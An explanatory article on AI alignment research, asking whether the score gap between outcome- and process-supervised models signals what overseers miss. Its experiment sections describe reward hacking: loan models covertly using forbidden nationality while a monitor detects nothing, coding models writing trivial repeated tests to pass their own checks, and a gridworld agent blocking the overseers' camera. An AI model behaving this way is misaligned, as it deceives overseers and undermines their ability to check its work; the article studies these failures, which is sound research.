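# Using the performance gap between process- and outcome-supervised models as a warning sign

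## What are process supervision and outcome supervision, and which gap is meant?

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways to train an AI model with rewards. Under outcome supervision, developers reward the model for its final result, regardless of the steps it took. Under process supervision, they reward each step according to how good it looks to an overseer, meaning the person, team or trusted AI system whose judgments train or check the model. Developers can train two copies of a model, one each way, and give both the same test. If the outcome-trained copy scores higher, it may have learned effective methods that its overseers do not understand, in which case the gap between the scores would be a warning sign. But the copy may instead have found a flaw in the scoring or had an easier training signal to learn from.

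Whether the size of the performance gap can serve as a warning depends first on which models developers compare. This is harder to specify because researchers use "process supervision" for at least three practices, only some of which relate to what overseers know.

### How reward trains a language model

A language model writes text one small piece at a time. It first learns to do this from a large body of existing writing. Developers then improve it by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a scoring procedure gives each attempt a number (the reward), and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely.

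*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and each answer gets a reward. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. If one answer in four is right and earns 1 while the others earn 0, the right answer is 0.75 above the average and the others are 0.25 below it. Training therefore makes the right answer more likely and the others less likely. Every word of the right answer gets the same credit, including the words in any bad step.

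In mathematics and programming, a program can determine the reward by comparing an answer with the known solution or running code against tests. Essays and open-ended advice can't be checked this way, so developers often use a reward model, a second model trained on examples of human judgment to score new answers in place of a person. Yang and colleagues stress that this score is still a proxy for what the developers want.

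Many models write out intermediate steps before the answer, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, which give overseers something to judge besides the result. But Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, caution that most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and that the written steps need not represent it. An overseer can therefore approve every line of a trace and still know little about how the model reached its answer.

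### Rewarding the result or the steps

Uesato and colleagues gave one of the models they trained this problem: a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day, so how many masks does he use every two days? The model correctly worked out that he uses six masks a day. It then wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two, and gave the correct answer, 12.

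Outcome supervision gives this solution full marks, while process supervision, done properly, marks down the second step. A trace error is a wrong reasoning step in a solution whose final result is correct. Outcome supervision cannot penalize trace errors because its reward depends only on the final result.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the outcome reward as 1 if a checker accepts the final answer and 0 otherwise. It defines the process reward as a sum, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one term for each of the T steps, where each term depends on the question and the steps written so far. The outcome reward is easy to obtain wherever a checker exists, but it doesn't show which step caused a success or failure. Step rewards provide more information but are harder to collect, and according to the textbook, a model can exploit them more easily if their designers specify them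 badly.

Real systems often mix the two. In a 2022 post, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Jungwon Byun of Ought, the organization that developed the research assistant Elicit, described the range using examples such as an AI adviser for business decisions. At the outcome end, developers train the adviser on business returns or other long-term measures, so it learns to recommend whichever trades, product launches and hiring decisions look good in hindsight. At the process end, the adviser imitates actions that a human supervisor judges to be good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools. A system in between imitates actions that people chose in advance, but uses predictions of the long-term measures to pick among those that look about equally good.

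*The Critical Horizon* (2026) defines a different kind of range, in which the learner receives a label marking a step as correct or incorrect once every *k* steps. With *k* = 1, nearly every step has a label, but once *k* reaches the length of the task, no step has one and only the outcome remains. This scale measures how dense the feedback is, whereas Ought's measures where the judgment comes from. A developer can label every step but derive all the labels from final results, which is maximal process supervision on this scale and close to pure outcome supervision on Ought's.

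### One name, three practices

The idea began in 2014, when Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed approval-directed agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each possible action after considering it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Actions are therefore judged in advance rather than by how they turn out. In a 2022 post, Stuhlmüller and Byun urged developers to build AI systems out of steps that people understand and to supervise those steps directly. They credited Christiano and Jonathan Uesato with anything new in the post.

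Later that year, Holden Karnofsky gave a plain version of the training rule in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* Developers ask the model for a plan that looks good to humans, and they base the reward on whether the plan makes sense to the people reading it, not on how well it would have worked. This is approval in the strict sense, meaning an overseer's forecast of how useful a step will be, made without seeing its results.

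The first experiments used human labels on finished solutions. Uesato and colleagues, who believed theirs was the first empirical paper on the distinction, showed annotators a maths problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and asked them to mark the first step with a major mistake. Steps before that one counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. This produced 9,856 step labels from 1,560 solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues scaled the method up to 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions, with labellers rating each step positive, negative or neutral.

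Collecting that many labels is expensive, and researchers soon looked for ways to do without human labellers. *LeanPRM* (2026) lists several of the methods that followed, including Math-Shepherd and OmegaPRM, which compute the label for a step from final results. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) describes the calculation. A model writes several continuations from the step, each ending in a final answer, and a program compares those answers with the known solution. The "soft" label is the share of continuations that end correctly, and the "hard" label is 1 if at least one does. If three of eight continuations succeed, the step gets a soft label of 0.375 and a hard label of 1. No one judges the step itself, and the labels contain errors of their own.

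The practice has spread to AI agents, which act through tools and software over many steps. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), this is because it is often unclear whether an individual action was correct, so developers have to estimate that from the eventual outcome. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the term "process supervision" even more broadly, for information about the correctness of steps that appears in a model's written thoughts after training on outcome rewards alone.

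Meanwhile, another line of work returned to approval. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained models on immediate rewards and approval, requiring that approval not depend on observing what the action led to. They note that this requirement rules out several of the automatic methods for producing step labels. They describe their approach as taking its aim from Christiano and its step-level rewards from Uesato and Lightman, while adding the requirement that those rewards not be built from outcome information.

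A paper that reports results for "process supervision" may be reporting on human labels, on labels computed from results, or on approval. Reppert, Rachbach and colleagues (2023) already observed in *Iterated Decomposition* that authors differed over what they meant by "process" and by "supervision". In their own experiments at Ought, a developer with access to the correct answers inspected the separate steps of a question-answering program and repaired those that failed. On one task, describing the placebo used in a medical trial, accuracy rose from 25% to 65%. The developer was supervising a process, but the supervision was used to improve a program rather than as a reward for training a model. There is also no outcome-trained counterpart to compare it with, so the result gives no evidence about the gap.

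Whether the performance gap can depend on what overseers know is determined by where the process labels come from. Suppose a step works for a reason no overseer understands. If the labels record overseers' approval, the step scores poorly, so process training doesn't push the model towards it, but outcome training does. A gap between the two models could therefore reflect something the overseers are missing. If the labels are instead computed from how often continuations reach the right answer, the step gets a high label because its continuations tend to succeed, and the "process-trained" model can learn it just as the outcome-trained one can. Comparing those two models tests two ways of delivering the same information about results, neither of which involves the overseers' understanding.

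Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who scores steps may be evaluating them directly or deferring to the outcomes they lead to. Their own annotators fell somewhere between the two, since they could see the reference solution. This probably matters little for grade-school arithmetic, because an adult can follow the steps without help. It would matter a great deal on a problem beyond the labeller's ability, because the labels would record what a person can recognize with the reference solution in view, which may be much more than the same person could judge without it.

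### The gap, and the two scores behind it

The gap is a subtraction:

gap = score of the outcome-trained model − score of the process-trained model

Both models take the same test, and the gap is positive when the outcome-supervised model scores higher. The gap can be calculated from either of two scores. The measured score is the one used in training or routine evaluation, such as the share of final answers that match the key, and it may be flawed. The true score is performance on what the developers want, which they estimate with tests kept out of training. A model can raise its measured score without raising its true score by reward hacking, which means getting a high measured score in a way the developers would reject if they understood it. The gap can then have opposite signs on the two scores.

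Numbers from Uesato and colleagues show how. They worked with GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. One model learned to imitate worked solutions written by people, which they count as process-based because every step it copies is a human step. They then trained a version of that model further on its own solutions, keeping only solutions that reached the right final answer. Suppose the developers are building a maths tutor. Routine evaluation counts right answers, but a tutor also has to show pupils sound steps. With the published error rates turned into success rates, the comparison looks like this:

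| | With outcome training added | Process-based training only | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score: problems with the right final answer | 79.8% | 77.7% | +2.1 points |
| True score: right answers that contain no faulty step | 87.9% | 88.6% | −0.7 points |

The outcome-trained model has the better measured score but slightly less sound steps. The difference in soundness is not statistically significant, so the table illustrates the arithmetic but does not prove that the models' ranking reverses between the two measures. The human raters also disagreed a good deal. For either model, the share of correct answers with a faulty step is under 5% if both raters had to object, and 18% or more if one objection was enough.

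The choice of true score matters as much as the noise. The bottom row covers only the problems each model got right. If the developers care about the share of all problems solved correctly by sound steps, they should multiply the two rows, which gives about 70.1% for the outcome-trained model and 68.8% for the other. The gap is then positive again, at 1.3 points. Developers who have not decided what the tutor is for cannot say which model is better, however carefully the raters work. Farquhar and colleagues found a far clearer reversal in a coding task, where their outcome-trained models earned higher measured reward but did much worse on held-out tests.

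Developers nearly always have the gap on the measured score, because routine evaluation produces it. Measuring the gap on the true score takes extra work. Here, people had to read through 200 correctly answered problems for each model, in a subject they understood.

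## Why might the gap reveal what overseers do not know?

Developers get the gap on the measured score almost for free, and there is an argument that they can learn something about their overseers from it. It has four premises:

1. Process training rewards a step only if overseers can see why it would help.
2. Outcome training rewards any step that raises the score, whether or not anyone understands it.
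3. The two training runs are alike in every other way. They start from the same model and use the same tasks, the same computing power and equally careful tuning.
4. The score is sound, so a model that scores higher really does better work.

If all four premises are true and the outcome-trained model scores higher, its extra points must come from steps whose value the overseers could not see. A large gap would then mean that the overseers are missing something important. The argument is strong in some settings, but developers usually can't establish any of the premises as firmly as it requires.

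### A chip layout that nobody has to understand

The best example in favour of this idea is a remark by Uesato and colleagues about chip layout, the task of deciding where each component goes on a computer chip. Developers can train a model to do this on outcomes alone, by measuring quantities such as a layout's power consumption and area, even if they know very little about the subject. To train it on process, they would need detailed expert knowledge to judge its individual decisions.

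Suppose developers without that knowledge try both kinds of training. Their overseers can't tell a clever placement from a pointless one, so the process-trained model learns little from their approval. The outcome-trained model still learns from the power and area measurements. The gap between the two would show roughly how much layout expertise improves performance on this task, and it should shrink if the developers hired experienced chip designers as overseers. Uesato and colleagues concluded from the example that human understanding has to improve for process training to be competitive in general, for instance through AI assistance or work with experts. They did not suggest using the gap to measure understanding, but that idea is closely related to their conclusion.

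Farquhar and colleagues offer some mathematical support for this argument. They compare two ways of training a model on a task with T steps. Ordinary RL (reinforcement learning) adjusts each step to raise the total reward of the whole episode, r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T. Their method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), adjusts step *i* to raise only rᵢ + Aᵢ, where rᵢ is the immediate reward and Aᵢ is the overseer's approval. They prove that if Aᵢ always equals the reward a perfect player would collect after the step, MONA finds a strategy that is optimal for the whole task. Ordinary RL cannot beat an optimal strategy, so in that case there is no gap. Therefore, if both methods optimize perfectly and ordinary RL still performs better, the overseers must have misjudged the future value of at least one step.

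The size of the gap does not prove how much the overseers don't know. For example, a model might have to choose between two opening placements, one leading to a final score of 80 and the other to 61. If the overseers estimate 60 for the better placement and 61 for the worse one, process training teaches the worse one and the gap is 19 points. If they instead estimate 62 for the better placement, the gap is zero, even though they still underrate it by 18 points. The gap depends on how many points the model loses by following the overseers' mistaken estimates.

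### Approving a plan is easier than devising one

People often recognize a good plan that they would never have thought of, and this affects what process training can teach. Under the strictest version of approval that Farquhar and colleagues consider, overseers imagine finishing the task themselves and approve only steps that would help them do it. The researchers think this is probably too conservative, because the overseer would have to be able to carry out the entire plan. They prefer that overseers predict how useful a step will be if the model continues from there, without seeing what the model does next.

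A process-trained model can therefore become better at a task than the people who trained it. Farquhar and colleagues also prove a version of this. They assume that the approval for each step is the score a human expert could expect to earn by taking over afterwards, and that the model picks the step with the highest sum of immediate reward and approval. The expert's own choice is always among the options, so the model chooses a different step only if it is at least as good by this measure. Over the whole task, the model's expected score is at least as high as the expert's and possibly higher, whereas a perfect imitator would only match the expert.

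So the gap differs from the outcome-trained model's lead over its overseers. If overseers working alone would score 50 on a test, the process-trained model 70 and the outcome-trained model 90, the gap is 20 points, but the outcome-trained model is 40 points ahead of the overseers. The other 20 points come from things the overseers could not have done themselves but could recognize as worth doing.

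Overseers also approve of steps that don't help. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, acknowledges in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023) that process-based supervision trains a model to propose steps that look better to people than they are. For example, a chip designer might approve every placement that follows a traditional rule, even if the rule wastes power. The outcome-trained model would learn to ignore the rule and would perform better. The overseers in this case don't know that their own rule is wasteful, but the better model need not have discovered anything clever.

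Overseers can also approve a step without understanding the thinking behind it. In the version of process supervision that Byrnes examines, a model might think for five hours in ways nobody can follow, then propose sending an email, and the overseers would judge only the email.

### The other premises

Outcome training doesn't always produce steps that nobody understands. Uesato and colleagues expect it to produce obscure strategies when those are the easiest way to a high score. Where familiar methods are easier, the model may improve just by applying them more reliably, for example by making fewer arithmetic mistakes. Its advantage over the process-supervised model would then come from steps that the overseers understand and would approve. To rule this out, developers would need to know that process training had already taught the process-supervised model everything its overseers approve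 of, and real training runs are never that thorough.

The two runs will probably differ in other ways too. Ought observed in 2022 that DeepMind and OpenAI had better infrastructure for reinforcement learning on outcomes than for collecting feedback on process, and that their research taste favoured outcome-based methods even where those worked worse. At such a company, the outcome-trained model benefits from better engineering. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this problem in their main experiments by giving both models the same rewards and changing only how far ahead training optimised for reward. A developer comparing two production models will rarely have a pair matched this closely.

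The hardest premise to check is that the score is sound. When the Go program AlphaGo played Move 37, experts took it for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this worked because the reward in Go, winning, is perfectly specified. Elsewhere, a strategy that no one can understand may be a good one that people never discovered, or a bad one that scores well because the scoring fails in unfamiliar situations. They add that people cannot reliably notice such a strategy or tell which kind it is.

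The proof about ideal approval doesn't help with this, because it applies to whatever score the model trains on, even a flawed one. Suppose the overseers refuse to approve a trick that fools the power measurement and ruins the chip. They are right by the true score, even though they have undervalued a useful step by the measured one. The outcome-trained model still comes out ahead on the measured score.

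The argument works best on tasks where developers have a reliable and complete outcome metric, but there they have less need of a warning because they can already measure what they want. Uesato and colleagues recommend outcome feedback for these tasks and process feedback mostly elsewhere. The argument is weakest on tasks like setting policy or forecasting decades ahead, where developers would badly want to know what their overseers are missing. As Ought noted, gathering outcome data for such tasks is expensive at best and sometimes impossible.

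### Outcome training should usually win

Even if the premises were stronger, a positive gap would not be very surprising. Ought conceded in a 2022 post that "you could almost always do better through end-to-end training", at least on any single metric. End-to-end training means adjusting every part of a system at once to improve its final results. Developers could start with a process-based system whose parts all have roles that people understand, then adjust the parts and keep the changes that raise one overall metric. The metric would go up, but the parts would soon stop doing their assigned jobs. Farquhar and colleagues likewise expect MONA to earn less reward than ordinary RL "almost by definition", because only ordinary RL optimizes total reward.

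History also supported Ought's view. Researchers in computer vision and language processing began with structured systems, then replaced them with end-to-end ones, which did much better on standard benchmarks. In early 2023, Reppert and colleagues thought process supervision was still ahead, because models were weak and complex tasks had to be broken into several model calls. But they expected outcome training to "eventually crush" it on performance unless someone built scalable infrastructure for process supervision. Byrnes is more pessimistic about the kind of advanced AI he expects, which would learn more like a human brain. He thinks process supervision might reduce such a system's performance so much that it could do nothing significant, though he allows that this may not apply to language models.

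There are exceptions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, reward models trained on step labels were better at picking out correct solutions than reward models trained on outcomes, at every amount of data tested. Looking further ahead can also make performance worse. Farquhar and colleagues describe a small decision problem in which a model that looks one step ahead earns 91 points, the most possible, and a model that looks two steps ahead earns −91. Perfect optimization over the whole task would never lose in this way, but real training often stops well short of it.

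If harmless training normally produces a gap, developers learn little from finding one. They need to look at how large it is compared with the gap on similar tasks, and whether it grows. Measuring growth cancels out constant differences between the two runs. For example, if better tuning gives the outcome-trained model a 6-point lead both early and late in training, but the whole gap rises from 8 points to 20, tuning cannot explain the 12-point rise. Reward hacking could explain it. Farquhar and colleagues expect any mismatch between what developers reward and what they want to matter more as reinforcement learning becomes more effective. A growing gap is a better reason to investigate than a merely positive one, but new knowledge and reward hacking can both make it grow.

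### Ignorance, hidden knowledge and deception

If all four premises are true and the developers have ruled out the innocent explanations, they can conclude that the overseers lack some knowledge, but not that the model has hidden knowledge or is deceiving them.

Hidden knowledge is information or skill that a model has and that overseers cannot see from its outputs. Overseers can see the position of every component in a finished chip layout, but they don't understand why the layout works so well. The model may not understand either, since training can teach it to place components well without teaching it why those placements work. Or it may be able to explain the layout clearly. Overseers approve a step by predicting how well it will work, so they can fail to see its point in advance and understand it as soon as they see the result.

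Some outcome-trained models reason in ways that overseers can't follow. *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025) reports that three of them, R1, R1-Zero and QwQ, often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their reasoning before giving a coherent answer. The reasoning of Claude models was more legible. The garbled passages might contain knowledge that helps the model, or they might be filler. A developer could find such passages by examining the traces, as the researchers did, without training a second model to measure a gap.

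Deception requires a model to lead overseers to false beliefs that serve its score or its aims, and a model that places components unusually well has not misled anyone by doing so. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) distinguishes deception from a "supervision gap", in which supervisors can't fully understand a model because they don't see some of its behaviour, misjudge it or monitor it too little. It treats such a gap as a trigger for deception, a circumstance in which deception becomes more likely. The performance gap could therefore at most alert developers to a situation in which a model would be able to deceive them. To confirm that a model was secretly using loan applicants' nationality, Farquhar and colleagues changed the nationality and saw the decisions change.

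Some of the interest in process supervision comes from a much more alarming possibility than an unexplained chip layout. Ought worried about models that can hide extensive knowledge, comparable to whole branches of science that people cannot follow. Developers who find a large gap have a reason to look for such hidden knowledge, but they do not yet have evidence that it exists.

### Splitting a 20-point gap

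The gap is a single number, so it can leave out a lot about how the two models differ. In an invented example, a company trains two models to lay out chips and scores them with a fast simulator. The outcome-trained model gets 85 and the process-trained model gets 65, so the gap is 20 points.

The engineers realize that they spent months tuning the first model and a week tuning the second. They give the second one equal attention and its score rises to 71, so 6 points of the original gap came from better tuning. Next they run both models through a slower, more accurate simulator that they had kept out of training. The process-trained model still gets 71, but the outcome-trained model drops to 76. It had learned to pack components in a pattern for which the fast simulator underestimates power use, and this was worth 9 points. The last 5 points survive both checks:

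gap = real improvement + exploited scoring errors + better tuning = 5 + 9 + 6 = 20

Two other companies could see the same total for quite different reasons:

| Points from | First company | Second company | Third company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 5 | 17 | −4 |
| Exploited scoring errors | 9 | 1 | 18 |
| Better tuning | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Gap on the measured score | 20 | 20 | 20 |

The second company's model may know a good deal about chips that its overseers don't. The third company's model does worse work than its process-trained counterpart and is very good at fooling the simulator. Someone who saw only the bottom row couldn't tell these companies apart.

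Even the real improvement may not reflect knowledge the overseers lack, because the model may only be doing familiar things more consistently. The first company would have to ask experienced designers to study the layouts to find out. The three parts are also not fully separate. Extra tuning might have taught the process-trained model to exploit the simulator too, so the engineers had to run both models through the slower test.

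### Who has come close to testing the idea

Nobody appears to have published a test of whether the gap between outcome- and process-trained models works as a warning sign. Researchers who expected a gap have mostly treated it as a loss to accept for safety. Farquhar and colleagues describe a trade-off in which developers accept lower observed performance to gain properties they may be unable to observe. But several groups have measured closely related gaps.

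Saunders and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, compared a model's ability to recognize flaws in an answer with its ability to explain those flaws to people. This is a more direct way to look for knowledge that a model doesn't communicate, because both scores come from the same model. They warn that the size of such gaps may depend heavily on the problem. They also point out that a gap can be innocent, since people easily tell cats from dogs by intuition but struggle to explain why a particular photo of a cat isn't a photo of a dog. A model could likewise fail to explain what it knows without concealing anything.

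The closest thing to this gap is the "legibility tax" that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI measured in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). The tax is the accuracy developers give up to get solutions others can check. They trained one model only to solve grade-school maths problems correctly, and another to write correct solutions that a smaller model, the verifier, would accept. To make the verifier harder to fool, they also rewarded the second model for convincing wrong solutions when it played a "sneaky" role. The first model was more accurate, but people working under time pressure found its solutions hard to evaluate. The tax isn't quite the same as the gap between outcome and process training, because both models were trained on final answers and neither was rewarded for individual steps.

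*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) gives developers a good reason for caution before they take such a tax as a sign that the more accurate model knew things it could not put in checkable form. The paper puts the tax in the OpenAI experiment at about 20 points, with 80% accuracy against 60%. In Kim and Lee's own version with smaller models, the tax was 34.7 points, with 57.0% accuracy for a model trained on correctness and 22.3% for one trained to be both correct and checkable. They then left the accurate model unchanged and trained a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions for the verifier. The translated solutions were right 56.9% of the time, which removed almost all of the tax.

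The translator preserved the accurate model's answers when it put them into a form designed for checking. Much of the tax probably came from training one model to do two jobs at once. Kim and Lee suggest it could also have arisen because the checkable model had no chance to reason before writing its proof. Either cause would lie in the training setup. However, Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check, so the translator may have lost some of the reasoning behind the answers.

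To test the outcome–process gap directly, researchers would have to vary what the overseers know, hold everything else fixed, and see whether the gap changes. Reading what models write is no substitute for this test. A post on OpenAI's alignment blog reports that versions of several frontier models saved during training reason explicitly about what their grader wants, without special prompting. The post treats this as evidence of reward-seeking, the pursuit of a grader's approval, but as a poor way to measure it systematically, because a model can act on its beliefs about the grader without stating them.

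## What did the gap mean in experiments where its cause was known?

Farquhar and colleagues built three small tasks, each with a loophole that a model could exploit only by combining several steps. They trained some models with ordinary RL and others with MONA, then checked which ones used the loophole. They were testing whether MONA prevents reward hacking, but because they had planted the loopholes, they could also tell where the extra points under ordinary RL came from. In all three tasks, these points did not come from knowledge of the subject that the overseers lacked.

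### How MONA changes training

Ordinary RL gives each step credit for everything that follows it. For step *i* of an episode, training tries to raise the expected value of

rᵢ + γrᵢ₊₁ + γ²rᵢ₊₂ + …

and so on to the last step. The discount γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 1, every later reward counts in full. This is how a model can learn a long plan, such as giving up a piece in chess to win the game twenty moves later.

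With γ = 0, only rᵢ is left, so training is myopic and gives the model no reason to set up later rewards. MONA keeps this short horizon but adds the overseer's approval, so its target is rᵢ + Aᵢ. Rewards at later steps don't count toward earlier ones, so any foresight that training rewards must come from the overseer.

There is also a version in between, with an optimization horizon of *h* steps. Leaving out discounts, it raises

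rᵢ + rᵢ₊₁ + … + rᵢ₊ₕ₋₁ + A

where A is the overseer's approval at the end of the window. A window of one step gives MONA, and a window that reaches the end of the episode gives ordinary RL. This is different from choosing a smaller γ. With γ = 0.5, the very next reward loses half its weight, while a reward ten steps away still counts a little. A window counts near rewards in full and ignores the rest. It isn't a perfect seal, though. The later steps inside the window have windows of their own, which reach further ahead, so distant rewards can still influence the current step indirectly. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to be less dangerous than optimizing for those rewards directly, but say the effect is hard to predict.

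The MONA paper's coding task shows how ordinary RL and MONA differ. The model first writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and its score depends on how many of its own tests the program passes. Suppose it can write either easy tests or thorough ones, and the overseer gives both sets 0.1 points for being correct. The program then passes all the easy tests, earning 1 point, or 60% of the thorough ones, earning 0.6. Ordinary RL credits the test-writing step with 1.1 points for the easy tests and 0.7 for the thorough ones, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits that step with 0.1 points either way, so the model has no reason to prefer easy tests.

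The two methods differed only in their optimization horizon, so better labels or more informative rewards could not have caused a gap. Farquhar and colleagues also chose training settings under which both methods worked.

This control makes the comparison narrower than one between outcome supervision and process supervision. The models trained with ordinary RL also received rewards for their intermediate steps, and the MONA models received a reward for the final result at their last step. The experiments isolate the effect of giving early steps credit for later results. A developer who compares pure outcome training with pure process training also changes the feedback, so a gap could have more causes.

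### Loans: using information the overseers had forbidden

In the loan task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google language model from 2024, read an invented loan application and summarized the factors that mattered. It then decided whether to accept or reject the applicant, seeing only its own summary. A second copy of the model, which the researchers did not train, acted as a monitor. It rated from 0 to 10 how much each summary mentioned or hinted at the applicant's nationality, and the rating became a penalty of up to 1 point. A decision earned 1 point if it matched the recorded right answer and lost 1 point otherwise.

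The researchers generated the applicants at random. They set the right answer to "accept" if an applicant's income exceeded their expenses and to "reject" otherwise, then flipped 30% of the answers. They then made every applicant whose answer was now "accept" Welsh and every other applicant English. Cash flow therefore predicted the right answer 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. Age, gender, education and occupation did not help predict it.

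In this design, the highest average reward a model can get by deciding on cash flow alone is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. To do reliably better, it has to use nationality.

Farquhar and colleagues trained five models with each method. The MONA models ended up at about 0.4, and the models trained with ordinary RL did clearly better. For both kinds, the monitor's penalty averaged below 0.002 out of a possible 1. A developer who looked only at these numbers would have seen that ordinary RL produced better loan decisions and that the monitor had found almost nothing wrong with them.

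To find the cause, the researchers changed the nationality in each application and left everything else alone, including the right answer. Two idealized models show what this test can reveal:

| Model decides by | Average reward, original nationality | Average reward, nationality swapped |
|---|---|---|
| Cash flow only | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Nationality only | 1.0 | −1.0 |

The models trained with ordinary RL scored much lower after the swap, while the MONA models' scores hardly changed. The ordinary RL models had been using nationality, which their summaries conveyed too indirectly for the monitor to detect.

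In one run, the researchers reversed the sign of the penalty by mistake, so the model earned points for mentioning nationality. It still left nationality out of its summaries and used it to decide, much as the penalized models had. This suggests that the penalty was not what taught those models to hide what they were doing. Farquhar and colleagues think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, and that this tendency shaped what it tried during training. If so, a model can learn to use information covertly even when nobody penalizes it for being open.

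The researchers also tested whether the trick needed both steps by giving the trained model's summaries to an untrained copy and having it make the decision. Early in ordinary RL, the untrained copy did nearly as well as the trained model, so the summaries were enough to sway even a reader that hadn't been trained with them. Later the trained model did much better than the copy, which suggests that its two steps had become coordinated. The way the model earned its extra points had changed during training, and the gap alone could not have shown this.

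The better-scoring model gained its advantage by using applicants' nationality, not by learning something about lending that the overseers didn't know. Nationality appeared in every application, and the researchers knew exactly how well it predicted the answer because they had arranged the data themselves. They had forbidden its use because it was discriminatory.

This is a flaw in the argument that a gap shows what overseers fail to understand. Overseers withhold approval from steps whose value they can't see, and also from steps they understand and reject. Both have the same effect on the gap, but better overseers should narrow only the part caused by missing knowledge. Experts should narrow the gap in chip layout, for example. Experienced loan officers would still refuse to approve the use of nationality, so the loan gap would stay as wide as before.

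The overseers did lack knowledge about the model itself. The monitor approved summaries as free of information about nationality when they were not. The model therefore had hidden knowledge, and by a behavioural definition it also deceived the monitor. A developer would have been right to treat the gap as a reason to investigate, and might have deployed the discriminatory model if they had taken the gap as a sign of better judgment about loans.

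The investigation would not have been easy for a real bank. Farquhar and colleagues knew the best score a legitimate model could reach, and they knew which detail to swap. A bank can't calculate that score, and it can only test for the forms of discrimination it has thought of. Testing the model on new applications wouldn't help if they had the same link between nationality and the right answer, because the model would go on scoring well.

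Other researchers have found that models readily learn this kind of shortcut. *Do models say what they learn?*, which reports preliminary research, describes a 7-billion-parameter chat model trained by reinforcement learning on a loan task. The model learned to follow simple biases, such as approving every Canadian applicant. This supports the finding that reward can teach such shortcuts, but it isn't evidence that MONA avoids them.

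### Coding: making the test easier

In the loan task, ordinary RL produced more decisions that matched the recorded answers, but in the coding task, its higher score did not reflect better work of any kind.

The model, again Gemini 1.5 Flash, receives a short programming problem and writes ten tests, each giving an input and the output that a correct program should produce. An untrained copy of the same model checks that each test is valid and correct, but not whether the tests together cover the problem. The model then writes the program, and its main reward is the share of its own tests that the program passes, with a small penalty for long code. The researchers had 1,149 problems and used 649 for training. Each problem came with ten to twenty other tests, which the researchers kept out of training and used to estimate the true score.

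Over ten runs with each method, the gap was positive on the measured score and negative on the held-out tests. A developer without the held-out tests would have picked the wrong model.

After about 300 to 400 training steps, both methods were producing better code. On a problem that asked for the first and last letters of each word to be capitalized, the ordinary RL model tested only single words and an empty string, while the MONA model also tested sentences. By about 500 steps, when asked to sort a list of numbers, the ordinary RL model wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and a program that returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's built-in sorting function, which solves the problem. Later in training, the ordinary RL model settled on repeating one test and writing a program that always returned the same value.

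Farquhar and colleagues suggest that the narrow tests may have been an early sign of reward hacking, appearing before it was clear in the training curves. This counts against using the gap as a warning, because the gap is the difference between two such curves. A programmer reading a few of the model's tests might have noticed the problem sooner.

The overseers had the programming knowledge they needed, since anyone who writes software knows that ten copies of one test are no better than one. The researchers deliberately left whether tests were repeated out of the scoring, to imitate situations where people can check only part of a model's work. Checking whether the tests covered the problem would probably have closed the gap, but adding a programmer who knew more about sorting would not have.

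They also confirmed that models trained with either method tried the multi-step trick, so lack of exposure alone does not explain why the MONA-trained model avoided it. Under MONA, the trick earned no extra credit at the step where the model wrote the tests, so training did not reinforce it. MONA does not provide this protection against hacks that fit inside a single step.

The size of the reversal is hard to interpret because the researchers told Gemini 1.5 Flash that it was a "bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution. They did this because the model was already good at problems like these, which left little room for training to improve it. Without the instruction, ordinary RL still learned the trick and MONA still did not, but MONA did not learn anything new either. The MONA model's improvement on the true score therefore depended on an artificially poor start. The researchers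 also believe that the instruction changed what the models explored, in ways that are hard to determine.

### A gridworld: blocking the camera

The third task, Camera Dropbox, uses no language model. An agent moves around a small grid and should push one of two boxes into a hole. The episode ends when a camera detects a box entering the hole. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, the episode continues and the agent can push both boxes into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box and loses 0.01 points for each move.

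Suppose the intended solution takes 6 moves and the trick takes 16. The agent then earns 0.94 points for the intended solution and 1.84 for blocking the camera. It gets the extra 0.9 points only by disabling the camera that the overseers were supposed to use to see when the job was done.

Because the grid is small, Farquhar and colleagues could calculate the best action in every position for each optimization horizon. They took the approval from an agent that behaved as intended. With a horizon of one step, the MONA agent pushed in a single box and left the camera unblocked. As they lengthened the horizon, agents blocked the camera more often, because the calculation at the first push could now include the second reward.

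The approval here was ideal in that it reflected what the designers wanted. The "ideal" overseer in the optimality proof, by contrast, would have approved of blocking the camera, so the gap in this task does not contradict the proof.

The researchers then made the approval worse by adding random noise. The MONA agent failed at the task more often, and the agents needed a longer horizon to do well. This part of the experiments is the closest to the original argument. The overseer misjudged which steps were useful, MONA learned less from it, and ordinary RL could make up for the missing guidance, so a wider gap did partly reflect a less knowledgeable overseer.

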